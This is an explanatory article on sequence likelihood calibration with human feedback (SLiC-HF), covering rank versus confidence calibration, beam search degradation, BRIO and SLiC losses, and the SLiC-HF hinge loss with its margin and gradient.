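# Sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF)

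## Sequence probabilities and the two meanings of calibration

Sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF) is a method for training a language model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to the better answer relative to the worse one. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize the score that a separate reward model gives its answers. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. SLiC-HF extends SLiC, a 2022 method that ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a reference text instead of by human judgment.

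In SLiC-HF, "calibration" concerns the order of the probabilities that a model gives to whole answers. This sense is often confused with the usual one in machine learning, where a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer, its sequence likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens:

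P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its sequence likelihood is their product, 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens, such products become too small for a computer to store accurately, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −1.02. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more probable answer.

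Longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods, mostly because a likelihood is a product of token probabilities, each below one. Forty tokens at 0.9 each give a likelihood of about 0.015, or −4.2 as a logarithm. Eighty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.0002, or −8.4, although the model is no less sure of any single token. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give this explanation for the length bias of sequence probability. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarization and school mathematics. The probability of the whole answer fell as answers grew longer. In translation, quality scores hardly changed with length, so the fall in probability on that task had little to do with quality.

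The usual remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which puts both answers in the example back at 0.9 per token. This can overcorrect. On the same tasks, Vashurin and colleagues found that per-token measures had the opposite bias and made longer answers look more certain. One explanation, from *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), is that tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities than tokens near the beginning, so a long response has a larger share of high-probability tokens and a higher average.

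A sequence's likelihood also depends on its wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the answers "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which name the same person but split the probability between them. A model may put nearly all its probability on texts that name the right president and still give each text a modest likelihood. Sequence likelihood is the probability of a particular string of words, which is only loosely related to the probability that the answer is true.

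### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

Before training a model on preferences, developers usually put it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with example answers and train the model to give each token of those answers a high probability. The loss for one example is −log P(y | x), the negative log-likelihood of the example answer y given the prompt x.

Sequence probability would order answers rather well if the training data held many different answers to every prompt, since better answers would presumably appear more often and the model would learn the frequencies. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SLiC, observes that most datasets hold a single answer per prompt. The model learns to give plausible answers a fairly high probability, but nothing in the data compares one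 plausible answer with another, so the order it gives them comes from generalization alone.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *BRIO* by considering a model with zero loss. It would place all its probability on the reference answer, leaving no basis for ranking two imperfect answers. They also had BART, a summarization model of the time, generate several summaries of each news article, and picked out the best and the worst by overlap with the reference summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability 54.80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

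A related experiment shows that SFT does little to make bad answers less likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, used a dialogue dataset with a chosen and a rejected answer for every prompt, and fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on the chosen answers only. The log-likelihood of the rejected answers also rose, sometimes above that of the chosen ones. The loss does not penalize the rejected answers, and they are similar to the chosen ones in language and subject. The model was small and old even in 2024, but the loss lacks this penalty at any model size.

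SFT is also limited by the quality of its examples. Zhao and colleagues note in the SLiC-HF paper that reference summaries often come from web pages, and that several studies found people preferred summaries from models trained with human feedback to the references. SFT cannot close this gap by imitating the references more closely.

A preference pair supplies the missing comparison. It consists of a prompt x and two answers, y⁺ and y⁻, of which a rater preferred y⁺. Such pairs are relatively easy to collect because the rater only has to choose an answer, not write an ideal one. But a pair doesn't record how good either answer is. If a rater prefers a summary with one factual error to a summary with three, the pair doesn't show that both contain errors.

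### Confidence calibration and rank calibration

Of the two kinds of calibration, preference pairs can teach rank calibration, which means that better answers to a given prompt have higher sequence likelihood. It can be measured by ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher likelihood. BART's 54.80% is a ranking accuracy, with word overlap used in place of human preference. Only the order of the likelihoods matters, so log-likelihoods of −30 and −31 count the same as −3 and −300.

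Confidence calibration means that answers given with confidence p should be correct a fraction p of the time, for every value of p. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

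ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

With invented numbers for 100 answers, the calculation looks like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
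| 0.8–1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13. Most of it comes from the last row, where the model has high confidence but is wrong a quarter of the time. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

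Two toy models show how far apart the two properties can be. Imagine 100 prompts, each with one right and one wrong answer, all forty tokens long, and take the average probability per token (the geometric mean) as the model's confidence. Model A gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its ranking accuracy is 100%. But its average confidence over the 200 answers is 0.97 and only half of them are right, so with ten equal bins its ECE is 0.47, which is dreadful. (Such a model could exist. The likelihoods of the whole answers are about 0.67 and 0.13, which leaves some probability for other texts.)

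Model B gives 0.5 to all 200 answers. Half of them are right, so its ECE is zero, even though its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes this known weakness, that predicting the dataset's average accuracy every time pushes ECE toward zero.

Model A is much easier to repair than model B. Given some answers with known correctness, one can fit a rule that turns 0.99 into 1 and 0.95 into 0, and Guo and colleagues describe several such methods that leave the network's weights unchanged. No such rule can help model B, since it would have to turn the same number into two different ones. The repair works for model A only because 0.99 means the same thing on all 100 prompts, so good rank calibration alone doesn't guarantee that post-processing can fix a model's confidence.

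### One prompt or many

Sequence likelihoods from different prompts are often not comparable. Suppose one prompt asks for a date, and the right date has a log-likelihood of −1 and a wrong one −3. Another prompt asks for a paragraph, and a good paragraph has a log-likelihood of −40 and a bad one −55. For each prompt, the better answer has the higher likelihood, but any cutoff low enough to accept the good paragraph also accepts the wrong date.

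A system only has to rank the answers to a prompt to choose the best one. If it should also abstain when it is likely to be wrong, it has to compare its confidence across prompts to decide which answers to withhold.

The reverse failure is also possible. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 or 0.05 to match. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and good for abstaining, but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Statistics pooled across questions can hide this. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a similar example using AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). The example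 has two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the first question are correct and all ten score 1, while one answer to the second is correct and all ten score 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

The split also appears in measurements. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of getting a confidence score, averaged over nine models and four sets of reasoning questions. Asking the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the lowest ECE, 0.005 after a simple rescaling, but was the worst method for telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The correct answer scored higher in 52.2% of pairs. Using the probability that the model gave to the rating "1" produced a higher ECE, 0.030, but the correct answer scored higher in 62.3% of pairs. The comparison is a little unfair to the 0-or-1 rating because the measure gives no credit for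 ties.

Raw sequence likelihood has a poor record as a guide to when a model should abstain from answering. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, which shares two authors with SLiC-HF, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled four answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They kept the answer with the highest likelihood and measured how well that likelihood separated correct answers from incorrect ones. For Google's PaLM 2, the AUROC was 0.398, worse than guessing, and dividing by length raised it only to 0.501. Asking the same model whether its answer was correct, and using the probability of "yes" as the score, gave 0.738. The model therefore had usable information about its own errors that its sequence likelihoods did not reflect.

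PaLM 2 is long out of date, and a test of misconceptions may put it at a disadvantage, since popular falsehoods are probable text. Zhou and colleagues found more favourable results for five newer reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. Their scores measure how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over the response, so they are related to sequence likelihood but not identical to it. For every model and every score, certainty was better at predicting which questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The score closest to sequence likelihood, the log-probability of the most probable token, was near or below chance at separating answers to the same question for four of the five models. A stronger model evidently does not automatically rank answers to the same prompt well.

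Comparisons across prompts can also mislead. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate on questions with more correct answers, but most estimation methods showed lower confidence on them. At least for sequence likelihood, this drop is expected if several good answers have to share the probability.

The literature uses "calibration" for both meanings. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use "rank-calibration" for a property across prompts: answers with lower uncertainty are better on average over a whole dataset. The "calibration" in SLiC and SLiC-HF is narrower. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues called sequence likelihood uncalibrated because it failed to rank a model's candidate outputs by quality, and in SLiC-HF both answers in a pair always belong to the same prompt.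 The ranking part of its loss depends only on the difference log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x). If both log-likelihoods dropped by 20 on one prompt and stayed the same on every other, that part of the loss would not change, but the prompt would compare differently with any cutoff for abstaining.

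## The method before human feedback

Badly ordered sequence likelihoods first became a practical problem in machine translation and summarization, where searching harder for probable text often produced worse text. SLiC came from attempts to fix this through training. Its experiments used models of at most two billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but SLiC-HF adopted both its procedure and its loss.

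### Why searching harder gave worse text

A language model assigns probability to a huge number of texts, and software has to pick one of them. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, which can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

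Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several partial texts at each step instead of one. It extends each of them with every possible next token, adds up the log-probabilities and keeps the texts with the highest totals. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a width of 2, B is kept after the first step in the example and has the highest total after the second. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search works well when the output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarization, and less well for dialogue or stories.

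In neural translation, a wider beam often made the output worse, which would not happen if better texts had higher likelihoods. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Wider beams than these produced worse translations, mainly because the translations were shorter. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, describe a decline in quality above a width of 5 as widely observed.

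In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Exact search is feasible because a text's log-likelihood can only fall as the text grows, so a program can drop any partial translation that already scores below a complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which is largely why its output was usable.

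Developers usually counter short output with length normalization, the division by length described earlier, but this treats only the symptom. On the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run it, exact search with length normalization produced translations of about the right length, but scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that the best strength for a length correction depends on the task and the beam width, so developers have to tune it for every model. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) also points to evidence that wide beams often find translations with an improbable beginning and a highly predictable continuation, and that these are worse too.

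Models also give too much probability to repeated phrases. A common remedy is trigram blocking, which stops the decoder from producing the same three-token sequence twice. In the 2022 SLiC paper, Zhao and colleagues note that such heuristics had become defaults in the standard software libraries, and they treat the need for them as a sign that sequence likelihood is uncalibrated.

The beam problem persists in newer models. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search over whole reasoning steps with three 2024 models of seven or eight billion parameters. When they scored candidates by the model's own perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability per token rises, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left accuracy flat for Qwen 2.5 and lowered it by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 and 3.9 for Mistral. With a separately trained scorer, the same change raised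 accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Their explanation is statistical. Treat each score as the true quality of a candidate plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and suppose that one of n candidates is right. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from luck alone. Once this bonus exceeds the true quality gap Δ between right and wrong, the search tends to pick a wrong candidate. The largest useful number of candidates is therefore about

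1 + exp(Δ² ÷ 2σ²)

which is between 2 and 3 when the gap equals the noise and about 91 when the gap is three times the noise. A somewhat better scorer is worth far more than a wider search. Training can supply one by making the model's own likelihoods less noisy as a guide to quality.

### BRIO, the forerunner

Liu and colleagues did this for summarization in BRIO. They had a fine-tuned model write 16 summaries of each training article, using diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and pushes the groups apart so that the candidates are not near-copies. They then sorted the summaries by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary: ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L the longest common subsequence. With S₁ as the best candidate, the ranking loss is

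Σ max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i)λ), summed over all pairs with i < j

where f is the length-normalized log-likelihood and λ a small constant. The loss is list-wise: it compares every candidate with every other and demands a larger lead the further apart two candidates stand in the ranking. The best of 16 has to beat the runner-up by λ and the last by 15λ.

Liu and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss on the reference summary because a model trained on the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but could no longer write them. Training still worked best with a large weight on the ranking loss. On CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with bullet-point summaries, BART scored 44.29 on ROUGE-1 before BRIO training. Its score rose to 45.08 with a ranking weight of 0.1, peaked at 47.78 with a weight of 100, and fell to 46.83 at 1,000.

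BRIO also improved the order of the likelihoods. The model ranked each article's best candidate above its worst 79.63% of the time, up from 54.80% for BART, though this is the easiest pair to rank. Over all 16 candidates, the average rank correlation between likelihood and ROUGE rose from 0.05 to 0.18, so the two still agreed only weakly. The improvement was enough for the model to benefit from a wider beam. As the beam width grew from 4 to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 44.29 to 42.79, while the BRIO model's rose from 47.78 to 48.23.

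Training a model to compare candidate summaries can correct errors it learned by imitating reference summaries. Of the 11,490 reference summaries in the test set, 331 contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART learned to imitate such references and used the phrase in 96 of its summaries. After BRIO training, the phrase never appeared, probably because candidates that contained it rarely scored well.

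### The SLiC procedure

BRIO trained on ROUGE and then reported ROUGE, which invites the suspicion that the model had learned the measure rather than the task. Liu and colleagues answered this in part by sorting the candidates by BERTScore instead, a measure that compares meanings through another model's internal vectors, and ROUGE-1 still reached 47.53. Zhao and colleagues avoided external measures in training altogether. Their procedure has four steps:

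1. Fine-tune a model on prompts with reference answers, in the usual way.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write several candidate answers (15 in most experiments) to each prompt in the same training set.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference, as measured in the model's own hidden states.
4. Continue training with a calibration loss, which moves the likelihoods toward the order of the scores, plus a regularization loss, which keeps the model close to where it started.

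The candidates are decoded once, before the last step begins, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new text throughout training. Step 3 also doesn't have to use a reference. The candidates' order can come from human preference, as in SLiC-HF, or from textual entailment, a test of whether the source text implies the summary.

Hidden states are the vectors that the model computes for each token on the way to its prediction. To compare a candidate ŷ with a reference ȳ, SLiC takes spans of n consecutive tokens from both and matches them by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point the same way:

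- Pₙ is the average, over all spans in the candidate, of the similarity to the closest span in the reference.
- Rₙ is the average, over all spans in the reference, of the similarity to the closest span in the candidate.
- Fₙ = 2PₙRₙ ÷ (Pₙ + Rₙ)
- s(ŷ, ȳ; x) = F₁ + F₂ + F₄ + F₈

A candidate that accurately covers only half of the reference has a high Pₙ and a low Rₙ, while one that covers everything but adds irrelevant material has a high Rₙ and a low Pₙ. Fₙ is high only if Pₙ and Rₙ are both high. Because the hidden states also depend on the prompt x, the same phrase can match well in one context and badly in another, which is impossible with plain word overlap.

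### Four losses and two regularizers

Zhao and colleagues compared four calibration losses. In the formulas, ℓ is the log-likelihood of a candidate, P is its likelihood and s is its similarity to the reference. Plus and minus signs mark the better and worse candidates of a pair. The last column gives the improvement over fine-tuning alone for PEGASUS, a model with about 500 million parameters. It combines the three ROUGE measures and is averaged over four summarization datasets.

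| Loss | Formula | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | max(0, β − ℓ⁺ + ℓ⁻) | +4.27% |
| Margin | max(0, β(s⁺ − s⁻) − ℓ⁺ + ℓ⁻) | +3.63% |
| List-wise rank | Σ max(0, β(j − i) − ℓᵢ + ℓⱼ), over pairs with i < j | +3.49% |
| Expected reward | −Σ sᵢPᵢ ÷ ΣPᵢ | +3.47% |

The rank loss compares two randomly drawn candidates and uses only which one is better. Suppose the better one has a log-likelihood of −12, the worse one −10, and β is 10. The loss is then 10 + 12 − 10 = 12. It falls linearly as the better candidate's log-likelihood rises relative to the other's, and reaches zero once the better candidate leads by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the other. The margin loss multiplies the required lead by the difference in similarity, so with the same β and a difference of 0.3, the required lead is 3. The list-wise loss is BRIO's without the length normalization. Expected reward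 has no β to tune. It treats the candidates as the only possible answers and raises the average similarity of an answer drawn from among them.

Because the rank loss scored highest on average, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than how similar each is to the reference. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since all four losses score within one percentage point of each other and the rank loss had the lowest ROUGE-1 on the Reddit dataset (30.34, against 30.99 for expected reward). Still, the rank loss, which SLiC-HF kept, is the simplest of the four, performs at least as well as the others on average, and needs only two candidates in memory at a time.

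A ranking loss constrains only the difference between two likelihoods, so on its own it leaves the model free to drift. Zhao and colleagues tried two regularizers, both computed token by token on the reference answer. Cross-entropy is the SFT loss again, −Σ log P(ȳₜ), where ȳₜ is the t-th token of the reference. KL divergence, Σ P(ȳₜ) log [P(ȳₜ) ÷ P_SFT(ȳₜ)], discourages the model from moving away from the fine-tuned model's probabilities, without pushing the reference answer's likelihood any higher.

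The two regularizers performed almost equally well, with improvements of 4.06% for cross-entropy and 4.09% for KL divergence. Without any regularizer the improvement was still 3.48%, about 85% of the full gain. In BRIO, by contrast, a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate text. The two setups differ in the base model, the loss and the normalization, so it is hard to tell which of these allowed SLiC to work without a regularizer.

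Most other choices also made little difference. Scoring candidates by ROUGE gave an improvement of 3.26%, close to the 3.20% from hidden states, but using the vectors of individual tokens without their context gave only 1.64%. Generating the candidates with ordinary beam search gave 3.70%, compared with 3.51% for random sampling and 3.26% for diverse beam search. The starting checkpoint made a larger difference. When Zhao and colleagues started from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best perplexity on held-out data, the improvement was 4.93%, compared with 3.96% from the checkpoint with the best ROUGE. These percentages are comparable only within each group because the experiments differ in their other settings. The final recipe combines the perplexity-selected checkpoint, beam search, the rank loss and KL divergence.

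### What changed after calibration

The clearest evidence of better ordering comes from an experiment with random sampling. Zhao and colleagues drew up to 20 summaries per prompt and kept the one with the highest likelihood. On the Reddit dataset, this selection made the fine-tuned model's results worse, lowering ROUGE-1 from 25.33 for a single random summary to 21.87 for the most likely of 20. After SLiC training on sampled candidates, the same selection slightly improved the results, raising ROUGE-1 from 29.85 to 31.04.

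The change is similar but smaller with beam search. On Reddit posts, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 27.78 with a beam width of 1 to 24.10 with a width of 20, while the calibrated model's stayed at about 30. On CNN/DailyMail, the fine-tuned model lost 0.8 points and the calibrated one gained 1.2. Zhao and colleagues say the calibrated models improve steadily with more candidates, although their figures contain some small dips. On the other two datasets, XSUM (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries) and SAMSum (chat dialogues), even the fine-tuned model scored higher with a width of 20 than with a width of 1.

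They also tested whether calibrated models still need length normalization, and counted the summaries that repeat a word or phrase back to back:

| Model | Length normalization | Average ROUGE change | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | Reddit repetition rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | No | −5.15% | 39.37 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | baseline | 44.74 | 0.90 |
| Calibrated | No | +3.31% | 46.44 | 0.03 |
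| Calibrated | Yes | +3.42% | 46.49 | 0.12 |

Length normalization raised the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail by more than five points, but it more than tripled the model's repetition rate on Reddit. It made almost no difference to the calibrated model's quality. Without it, the calibrated model repeated itself less often than the human-written Reddit summaries, which had a repetition rate of 0.09%. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the original length bias. According to its introduction, models underrate long texts, as in translation, but its discussion of these results describes fine-tuned models as biased toward longer texts.

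The benefit did not shrink noticeably with model size, at least over the range Zhao and colleagues could test. Calibration with five candidates raised ROUGE-1, averaged over the four datasets, by 1.8 points for a model with 50 million parameters, 1.4 at 200 million, 1.5 at 500 million and 1.6 at two billion. On CNN/DailyMail, the smallest model scored 45.12 after calibration, nearly level with the 45.40 of the largest model without it, which has about forty times as many parameters. The gap was wider on XSUM, where the smallest calibrated model scored 42.88 and the largest uncalibrated one 48.94.

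For the final comparison they calibrated the largest model on eight tasks and set it against the best published results of the time:

| Dataset and task | Measure | Earlier best | Fine-tuned | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, news summaries | ROUGE-1 | 47.78 | 44.31 | 47.97 |
| RedditTIFU-long, post summaries | ROUGE-1 | 30.31 | 28.73 | 32.03 |
| XSUM, one-sentence summaries | ROUGE-2 | 27.1 | 26.77 | 27.09 |
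| SAMSum, dialogue summaries | ROUGE-2 | 29.60 | 29.21 | 29.88 |
| WebNLG, text from structured data | ROUGE-2 | 55.40 | 52.97 | 55.52 |
| CommonGen, sentences from given concepts | ROUGE-2 | 37.40 | 36.17 | 38.49 |
| SQuAD, question writing | ROUGE-L | 52.13 | 52.59 | 53.28 |
| MSMARCO, question answering | ROUGE-L | 69.77 | 70.73 | 71.06 |

BRIO set the earlier best score on CNN/DailyMail with a much smaller model, and a model with 268 billion parameters set the one on XSUM. On the last two tasks, the fine-tuned model already beat the earlier best, and SLiC only widened the lead. The calibrated models also had ten candidates per prompt, while the fine-tuned ones had five. This probably matters little, since going from five to ten added less than 0.3 points on any dataset for the 500-million-parameter model.

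All of these results are ROUGE scores. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask people which summaries they preferred or measure expected calibration error (ECE). Although training used hidden states, ROUGE isn't a fully independent test, because it and the SLiC similarity both reward closeness to the same reference text. The results show that the models wrote text closer to the references and ranked their own candidates better by that standard, but not whether readers liked the text more or whether a likelihood could serve as a probability of being right.

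BRIO partly addresses the question of confidence by measuring ECE for single tokens, counting a token as correct if it could be matched to the reference summary. With BRIO's training, ECE on CNN/DailyMail fell from 0.41 to 0.27, as accuracy rose from 37% to 43% and average confidence fell from 74% to 67%. The model was still far too confident, but a token that differs from the reference isn't necessarily a mistake, so this ECE overstates the problem by an unknown amount.

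Human raters later evaluated a related method for translation. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) scored 16 candidate translations of each sentence with an automatic quality model. They then trained the translation model so that its log-likelihoods correlated highly with these scores, adding an SFT term on the best candidate. Unlike the rank loss, the correlation objective uses the size of the quality differences as well as their order. Bilingual raters compared 200 English–Chinese translations from the calibrated seven-billion-parameter model with those from the uncalibrated one, and scored the calibrated model higher in 106 cases and lower in 32. After calibration, beam search with a width of 5 did about as well as drawing 100 samples and using a quality model to choose one.

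Wu and colleagues also found that the average log-likelihood per token tracked expert ratings of translations of different sentences better than CometKiwi, a quality model trained on human ratings. Their loss compares only translations of the same sentence, so the improvement within prompts seems to have carried over to comparisons between prompts. Translation is a favourable case because the source sentence largely fixes the content and length of a good answer.

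### Which candidates to train on

SLiC used whatever candidates beam search returned. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, tested whether choosing candidates more carefully improves results. They worked with long hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers, for which only four candidates per document fitted in memory. They built a large pool of candidates for each document and varied only the rule for choosing the four.

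One study trained summarization models for relevance and faithfulness separately. For relevance, meaning overlap with the reference summary, it used BRIO's ranking loss on 20 model-written candidates. For faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source document, it used a loss that contrasts the reference and its paraphrases with corrupted versions, in which a program had swapped names and numbers or filled in invented phrases. This second loss acts on hidden states rather than likelihoods, so it is less similar to SLiC.

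For relevance, the best rule was to take the four candidates to which the model assigned the highest probability. This raised a combined relevance score by 0.128 standard deviations, averaged over the three fields, while the four least probable candidates raised it by 0.062. Sets with large quality differences between neighbours in the ranking (0.110) also did better than sets with small ones (0.067). Random choice also reached 0.110, which suggests that avoiding bad rules matters most. Averaged over all the rules, relevance rose most for the hospital records (0.211), whose reference summaries often contain claims that the records don't support. It rose by 0.044 for the chemistry papers and 0.027 for the biomedical ones.

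The pattern reversed for faithfulness. Training worked best when the model found the corrupted summaries probable and the faithful ones improbable. This rule raised the faithfulness score by 0.179, against 0.083 for the opposite rule. Adams and colleagues suggest the losses as a possible explanation for the difference. A ranking loss changes the likelihoods directly, so a set that contradicts the model's current order forces large updates and may damage what the model learned in fine-tuning. They describe all their findings as trends, since the rules change several properties of a set at once.

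The goals of relevance and faithfulness also conflicted. Training for faithfulness lowered relevance by 0.067 on average. In a small check, chemists read three abstracts for each of 25 papers. They marked an average of 3.24 errors per abstract from the fine-tuned model, 3.10 from a model trained for relevance and 1.90 from one trained for faithfulness, but ranked the most faithful abstracts as the least relevant. The conflict eased when the candidate sets were chosen so that the more relevant summaries were also the more faithful ones. With such sets, the ranking loss improved the average of the two scores by 0.100, compared with 0.059 for the other selection rules.

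## The training loss with human feedback

SLiC-HF keeps the rank loss from the 2022 method but takes the order of the answers from human preferences. It also replaces the KL regularizer of the earlier recipe with cross-entropy, which Zhao and colleagues chose for its simplicity. For one training example, the loss is

L(θ) = max(0, δ − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x)) − λ log P(y_ref | x)

- x is the prompt, here a Reddit post.
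- y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and the rejected answer. The preference comes from a human rater or from a model trained on raters' choices.
- P(y | x) is the sequence likelihood under the model in training, and θ stands for that model's weights.
- δ is the margin, the lead in log-likelihood that the preferred answer needs.
- y_ref is a target text that the model should continue to find probable.
- λ sets the weight of the second term.

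The first term is the hinge loss and the second is the ordinary SFT loss on y_ref. The paper writes the margin as β where it restates the 2022 loss and lists its settings, but as δ in the final formula. δ is the safer choice because β means something else in direct preference optimization (DPO).

### The margin

Suppose the preferred answer has a log-likelihood of −42 and the rejected one −40, which makes the rejected answer about 7.4 times as probable as the preferred one. With δ = 1, the hinge loss is 1 + 42 − 40 = 3. Two units come from the difference in log-likelihood and one from the margin δ. Suppose that after some updates, the log-likelihoods are −40.5 for the preferred answer and −41.8 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 3.7 times as probable as the other. The expression gives 1 + 40.5 − 41.8 = −0.3, which is negative, so the loss is 0.

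Without a margin, the loss would be zero even if the two answers were equally probable. A margin of 1 requires the preferred answer to be about 2.7 times as probable as the other, far less than the factor of 22,000 implied by SLiC's margin of 10. The margin applies to the whole answer, regardless of length. For a 37-token summary, raising each token's probability by less than 3% adds 1 to the log-likelihood. But margins add up across pairs, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, meeting both margins puts A's log-likelihood at least 2δ above C's.

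*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) tested the loss on a toy problem, with δ varied from 0 to 2 and λ set to 0 or 1. The answers were numbers between −10 and 10, and a simulated rater preferred numbers near two peaks. The margin limited how far apart the log-probabilities of two numbers could move, which smoothed the learned distribution unevenly. The second term pulled the distribution back toward the original model, as intended.

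### The gradient

Write d for the lead, log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x). The hinge loss equals δ − d while the lead is too small and zero afterwards, so its gradient has only two forms:

- if d < δ: −∇log P(y⁺ | x) + ∇log P(y⁻ | x)
- if d > δ: 0

While a pair falls short of the margin, gradient descent pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, both with a weight of exactly 1. A pair that falls short by 0.1 gets the same weight as one that falls short by 30, so a single badly misranked pair, perhaps one where the rater clicked on the wrong summary, cannot dominate a batch. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses this constant slope in a proof about mislabelled data. The proof holds for training that stops before any pair reaches the margin.

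The disadvantage is that the loss does not prioritize large errors. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, criticize fixed margins because they cause large updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. They analysed smooth losses, but the problem is sharper with the hinge, which gives a full update even to a correctly ranked pair with a lead of 0.9. They propose a separate margin for each pair, large for misranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones. However, some margin seems useful. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used a related loss and found that as they raised the margin, the quality of generated text first improved and then declined.

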